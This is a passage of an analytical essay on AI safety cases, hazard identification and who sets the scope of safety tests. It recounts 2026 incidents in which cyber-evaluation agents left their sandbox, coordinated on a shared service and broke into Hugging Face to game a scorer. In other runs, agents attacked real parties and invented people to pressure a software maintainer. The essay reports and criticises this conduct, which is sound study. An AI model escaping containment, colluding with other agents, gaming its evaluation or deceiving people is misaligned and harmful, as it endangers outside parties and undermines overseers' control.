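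*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem how to identify risk events systematically when some have no historical precedent. Developers still have good reason to try, even though doing it perfectly is difficult. Goemans and colleagues suggest using both methods to support their completeness claim, and developers could already apply them to the software, staff and permissions around a model.

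A better defence is that an inability argument doesn't need a complete list if the model is weak enough. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, an early language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a reader can agree without listing the possible catastrophes. They recommend showing that a model fails even easier versions of the dangerous tasks, which leaves a margin for whatever the testers overlooked. The margin shrinks as models improve, so the list matters most for the most capable models.

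### Authors who look for support

Critics of safety cases have long worried that the people who write them want to show that a system is safe. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would focus on finding possible failures. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice.

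Clymer and colleagues adapted Haddon-Cave's idea of a risk case. They want independent experts to write one against each AI system, and a regulator to decide after reading both it and the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that authorities including the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that adding a risk case would fail to reveal gaps in the safety case.

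Barrett and colleagues also use the comparison with a trial. They expect the opposing biases of the defence lawyer and the prosecutor largely to cancel out. They recommend challenges from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outsiders. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. But opposing biases can't cancel out an oversight that both sides share, just as a court won't hear from a witness neither lawyer has heard of.

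*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also observes that outside reviewers usually become involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for defeaters throughout and to document the search, as engineers do with hazards. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes the simpler safeguard of doing the hazard analysis first. People doing that analysis are trying to show that hazards exist, so their bias is the opposite of that of people arguing that a system is safe.

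### Whether written assumptions get challenged

Goemans and colleagues give a good reason to prefer a safety case to a plain test. A developer that releases a model after it fails some dangerous tasks already assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks and cover the attacks that matter. Writing these assumptions down lets others identify exactly where they disagree.

Google DeepMind made it possible to check this by publishing a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert, and tests indicate that it lacks them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months examining the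 document.

The reviewers focused on a written premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They found two counter-examples in which people caused such harm without stealth, because they had permission to change an important system. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million.

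The CrowdStrike example is a serious problem for the premise. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses fall below $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. They had to choose a threshold because Google DeepMind's document doesn't define severe harm. The written argument did help here, because it stated a premise about human employees that people could dispute, which a report of test scores alone would not have done.

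Google DeepMind's safety policy covers misuse, AI research and misalignment. The reviewers noticed that it omits combinations of these, such as a malicious user working with a misaligned model. It also omits harm from honest mistakes and from groups of AI systems, both of which appear in another of the company's papers. Readers can criticize the arguments in a safety case, but they need another source or their own list of hazards to find what it omits.

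The review took about four person-months, which is a lot for a company in a hurry to release a model. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the structure of the argument, because nobody gave a similar team only the test results for comparison. There is also no evidence that the review changed a decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had written it only as research.

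### A brainstorm at an imaginary company

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a trial of writing a safety case. Four people, with support from two others, spent 12 weeks playing the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The team looked for defeaters in its safety case for the agent by reviewing objections to Google DeepMind's case, holding a group brainstorm, and checking each step of the argument while drafting it.

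Of the 18 defeaters they listed, 11 concerned the inability argument they had inherited from Google DeepMind, four RobotCorp's own safeguards, and three the case as a whole. One objection was that nobody had explained where the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 came from.

When the team compared the case with British government guidance on insider risk, which is about employees who harm their own organization, they found hazards that the brainstorm had missed. The agent might influence employees to do harm, teach new skills to an employee who already meant harm, or help another attacker gain access to RobotCorp's systems. Security specialists had already thought about the human versions of these problems. Borrowing a list from another field took little effort and revealed these gaps, but such a list includes only hazards that people in that field have encountered.

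Two separately made lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many hazards are missing from both. Suppose a developer lists 12 hazards, and outsiders who haven't seen that list name 10, including 8 of the developer's. The developer then found 80 per cent of the outsiders' hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 15 in total, of which the two lists contain 14. With only 3 in common, the estimate rises to 40, of which the lists contain 19. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to imagine, because both teams will tend to miss the same ones.

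One of RobotCorp's 18 defeaters challenged the claim that the team had identified all remaining risks. The objection was that working with the agent for a long time might change employees' behavior in ways nobody could foresee. The team rated it as severe and noted that neither more evidence nor better arguments could settle it. They also changed the decision the case was meant to support, from whether to deploy the agent to only whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence.

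## The 2026 agent incidents and who sets the scope of safety tests

In the RobotCorp example, the team looked for missing hazards on paper. OpenAI came across one in practice in July 2026, while measuring how well two of its models could attack software. The models were running as agents, which take many steps on their own with ordinary computing tools, in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for something that would raise their scores. In a technical report that August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

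### What the controls were meant to stop

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its products have and relied on the test environment to contain the models. According to OpenAI, the network controls were meant to address three risks: unauthorized outgoing traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and too little information about what a model was doing on the network. Some tasks needed software packages or web pages, so the company balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

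Reaching the internet was therefore a listed hazard, but the threat model underestimated who might try it. OpenAI blames a combination of unexpected coordination between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes to the internet. It now advises other organizations to stop assuming that an attacker has only one person's limited attention. The designers of Fukushima had likewise listed tsunamis as a hazard but underestimated them.

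### Signs from May to July

Warning signs had appeared in May, during training, when agents that needed a file they couldn't reach tried to get onto the internet and began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through that service, and an internal team had noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

On 27 June an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity made the service unavailable, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

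OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand why communication between agents mattered. Other employees had known about the board for weeks. Staff seem to have treated each episode as a familiar kind of problem, such as an outage or a software flaw. OpenAI notes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A hazard outside those categories is therefore harder to recognize, even when there is evidence of it.

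OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response, but it says so with hindsight, and security teams see many alerts that come to nothing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, after another alert.

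### Tasks that no model had solved

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software. Its creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

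Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had let some work far longer than its products allow. Training had also encouraged this behaviour. Some agents earned rewards after getting around the limits of their environment, and OpenAI later found that such attempts had become more common during one training run.

ExploitGym measured whether an agent could break into the target, but did not score what the agent did when it couldn't. OpenAI has since written an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products.

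That is useful, but the incident happened under research conditions, not product conditions. A rate a hundred times lower also gives the same number of attacks with a hundred times as many agents. The new evaluation covers a hazard only because it has already occurred.

Some of OpenAI's other changes depend less on predicting the next failure. It is adding independent layers of isolation, on the assumption that agents may break through any one of them. Staff are also now expected to pause an activity if a monitor raises a serious alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. By contrast, the test on 27 June continued by default. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although a monitor built after an incident is more likely to detect it.

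### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. It also let two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine the evidence. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

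The two descriptions are compatible, because they are about different probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{attack}) = \Pr(\text{conditions}) \times \Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{conditions})$$

OpenAI's word "outlier" refers to how rarely the conditions occur together. Once they were in place, the attack was normal behaviour, which is what the 90 per cent figure measures. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the others.

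The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that had already found the board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never took part in it. The agents were also copies of a few models reading the same messages, so the 533 agents are much weaker evidence than 533 independent trials.

The attack was exceptionally large, but calling it an outlier is too reassuring because it arose from ordinary features of OpenAI's research. More than a fifth of the tasks had no known solution, OpenAI wanted its models to be persistent, and agents had been leaving notes in shared services since May. According to its list of publications, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its own cyber evaluations.

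Wijk and the other outside investigators also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report emphasizes their search for solutions online. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The agents attacked a company to get past a safeguard that apparently did not exist, a motive that few people would have included in a threat model.

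### The UK institute's incident

A week after OpenAI made its incident public, AISI discovered one of its own. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

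AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape. It wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary.

So the testers left the limits of the task mostly unstated. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, AISI classed GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network and were not needed to complete the task.

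Badly specified tasks also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But other agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so fixing impossible tasks would not remove the hazard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

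One possible excuse is that the agents thought everyone involved was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to test this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results, which is further evidence that the summer's events were not just one company's bad luck.

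AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes. By 1 October it had made them and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

| | Before the incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Standard in cyber tests | Staff must justify it each time |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, which noticed the problem afterwards | Monitoring of each evaluation as it runs, able to block actions |
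| Design of tests | Relied partly on models to keep to the task | Assumes that a model may exceed its task, and checks that the intended solution works |

The last row matters most for the choice of uncertainty set. In October, AISI (2026) stated that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Reactor engineers call this principle defence in depth, but testers still have to list the ways a model could get out of the environment.

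AISI also based a test on the failure. In September it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Searching for earlier cases

Anthropic's search of its own records also had a scope problem. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January.

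Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Anthropic's model Claude examined them more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In all four, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The fourth case had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months and was discovered because someone outside the company was going to look at those files.

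### What outsiders may examine

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work with the company's staff and data. They had access to more than a thousand full transcripts, far more than a tester who can only send questions to a finished model would have. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six days over three trips, because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps and questions that their drafts had raised.

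OpenAI also set the scope of the independent report. It limited the report to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the episodes during training in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. Readers therefore can't learn from the report whether staff should have stopped the test on 27 June, although that date falls within the period. The public has only OpenAI's account of how it judged the early signs.

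OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. Such a statement is a good safeguard against misleading cuts, but readers can't learn from it what lay outside the agreed questions.

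In September 2026 OpenAI set out its priorities for outside assessors more generally, with four areas of work, seven principles and terms for redaction. In November it reached agreements with four evaluators that also limit what they may publish.

The timing of access is also in dispute. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that testing only the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's account supports this. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have included it. The first signs appeared during training. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but the behaviour would probably have looked very rare in a test that used a product's instructions and safeguards.

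Tests of finished models can still reveal whether a known tendency has survived training, as AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra shows. But they come too late to prevent harm that occurs while a company is building or testing the model.

### Why developers want some control

Developers have real reasons not to hand over the whole decision. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and access to a powerful model with its safeguards off would be valuable to a thief. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, held workshops on the risks of outside access. The resulting paper, RUSI (2026), drew on 39 experts and matched types of access to the risks each creates.

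The 2026 incidents add a stronger reason, because they showed that outside evaluators can themselves lose control of a model. AISI lost control of models that Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied. The security company Irregular admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its test environments sometimes had internet access by mistake and that some models then took offensive actions in the real world. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI responded that it would review outside testers' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a test. A developer that lends out a dangerous model can reasonably insist on such reviews.

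But this argument only justifies letting the developer control how outsiders run a test, not which harms they study, which dates they examine or which conclusions they publish. The need to protect trade secrets also justifies removing technical details, but it doesn't justify withholding bad results, which aren't trade secrets.

A more awkward argument is that access is voluntary, so companies may stop inviting evaluators who publish everything. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. Their candour is to their credit, but it confirms that evaluators who need a company's invitation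 have to consider how the company will react.

A government body can be in the same position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI lost its early access for 17 days. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognizes that risks now arise during development, but says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

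### Risks named in law and agreements

Legislators can take part of the list out of the developers' hands. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
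- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for risks beyond this fixed minimum. A developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of serious incidents and near misses, so an event like the Hugging Face attack should influence the next list. The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and makes the first decision about which are systemic. The AI Act gives the European Commission power to enforce its rules for these models from August 2026, so the Commission can now challenge that decision.

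California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a closed definition. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
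- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its own framework, but a developer can't remove anything from this list. Adding a new kind of conduct requires a new law, so the list can't grow quickly either. The Hugging Face attack involved conduct on the list, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests harm near the threshold, so under this definition the attack matters only as evidence that something much worse could happen. The law does at least cover more than finished products, since large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

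The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. An auditor with no outside standard to apply will depend on the client to say what the audit should cover.

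### Four candidates for setting the scope

The developer, the outside assessor, the regulator and the people who may be harmed each have some claim to decide what a safety test covers.

| | What they know | What they want | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training runs, prototypes and internal alerts | To avoid accidents, but also to release models and protect secrets | Its board and owners, and the law where one applies |
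| Outside assessor | Several developers' models, but only what each one shows | A reputation for independence, but also to be invited back | Its funders and readers, and the developer under contract |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Public safety, but also what its government wants | Legislators and courts |
| Affected public | Its own systems, habits and losses | Not to be harmed | Nobody, since it has no formal part in the decision |

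One reason to let the developer set the scope of safety tests is that it knows the most about its own systems. Only OpenAI could have noticed in May that its agents were leaving notes for one another. But some of its employees did notice, and the tests continued, so knowledge was not enough. The developer also loses the most from a wide scope, because each added hazard can delay a release or stop a line of research.

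Outside assessors are better placed to question what staff have come to see as normal. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing to share data with an outside assessor. But assessors can't ask about a prototype they have never heard of, and their independence is limited while developers control their access. A regulator with the power to demand access for them could solve the access problem, but the 17 days in September showed that a government may also restrict testing for reasons of its own.

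The people affected knew the least about AI but did some of the most useful work. Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and a volunteer or employee reading code stopped the worst of the attacks in AISI's test. Nobody had asked them whether a test with live internet access was an acceptable risk, and the testers contacted them only afterwards. Testers can't consult everyone an agent might reach, but before deciding that a hazard is too unlikely to include, they could consult the companies that host code and data, which are predictable targets.
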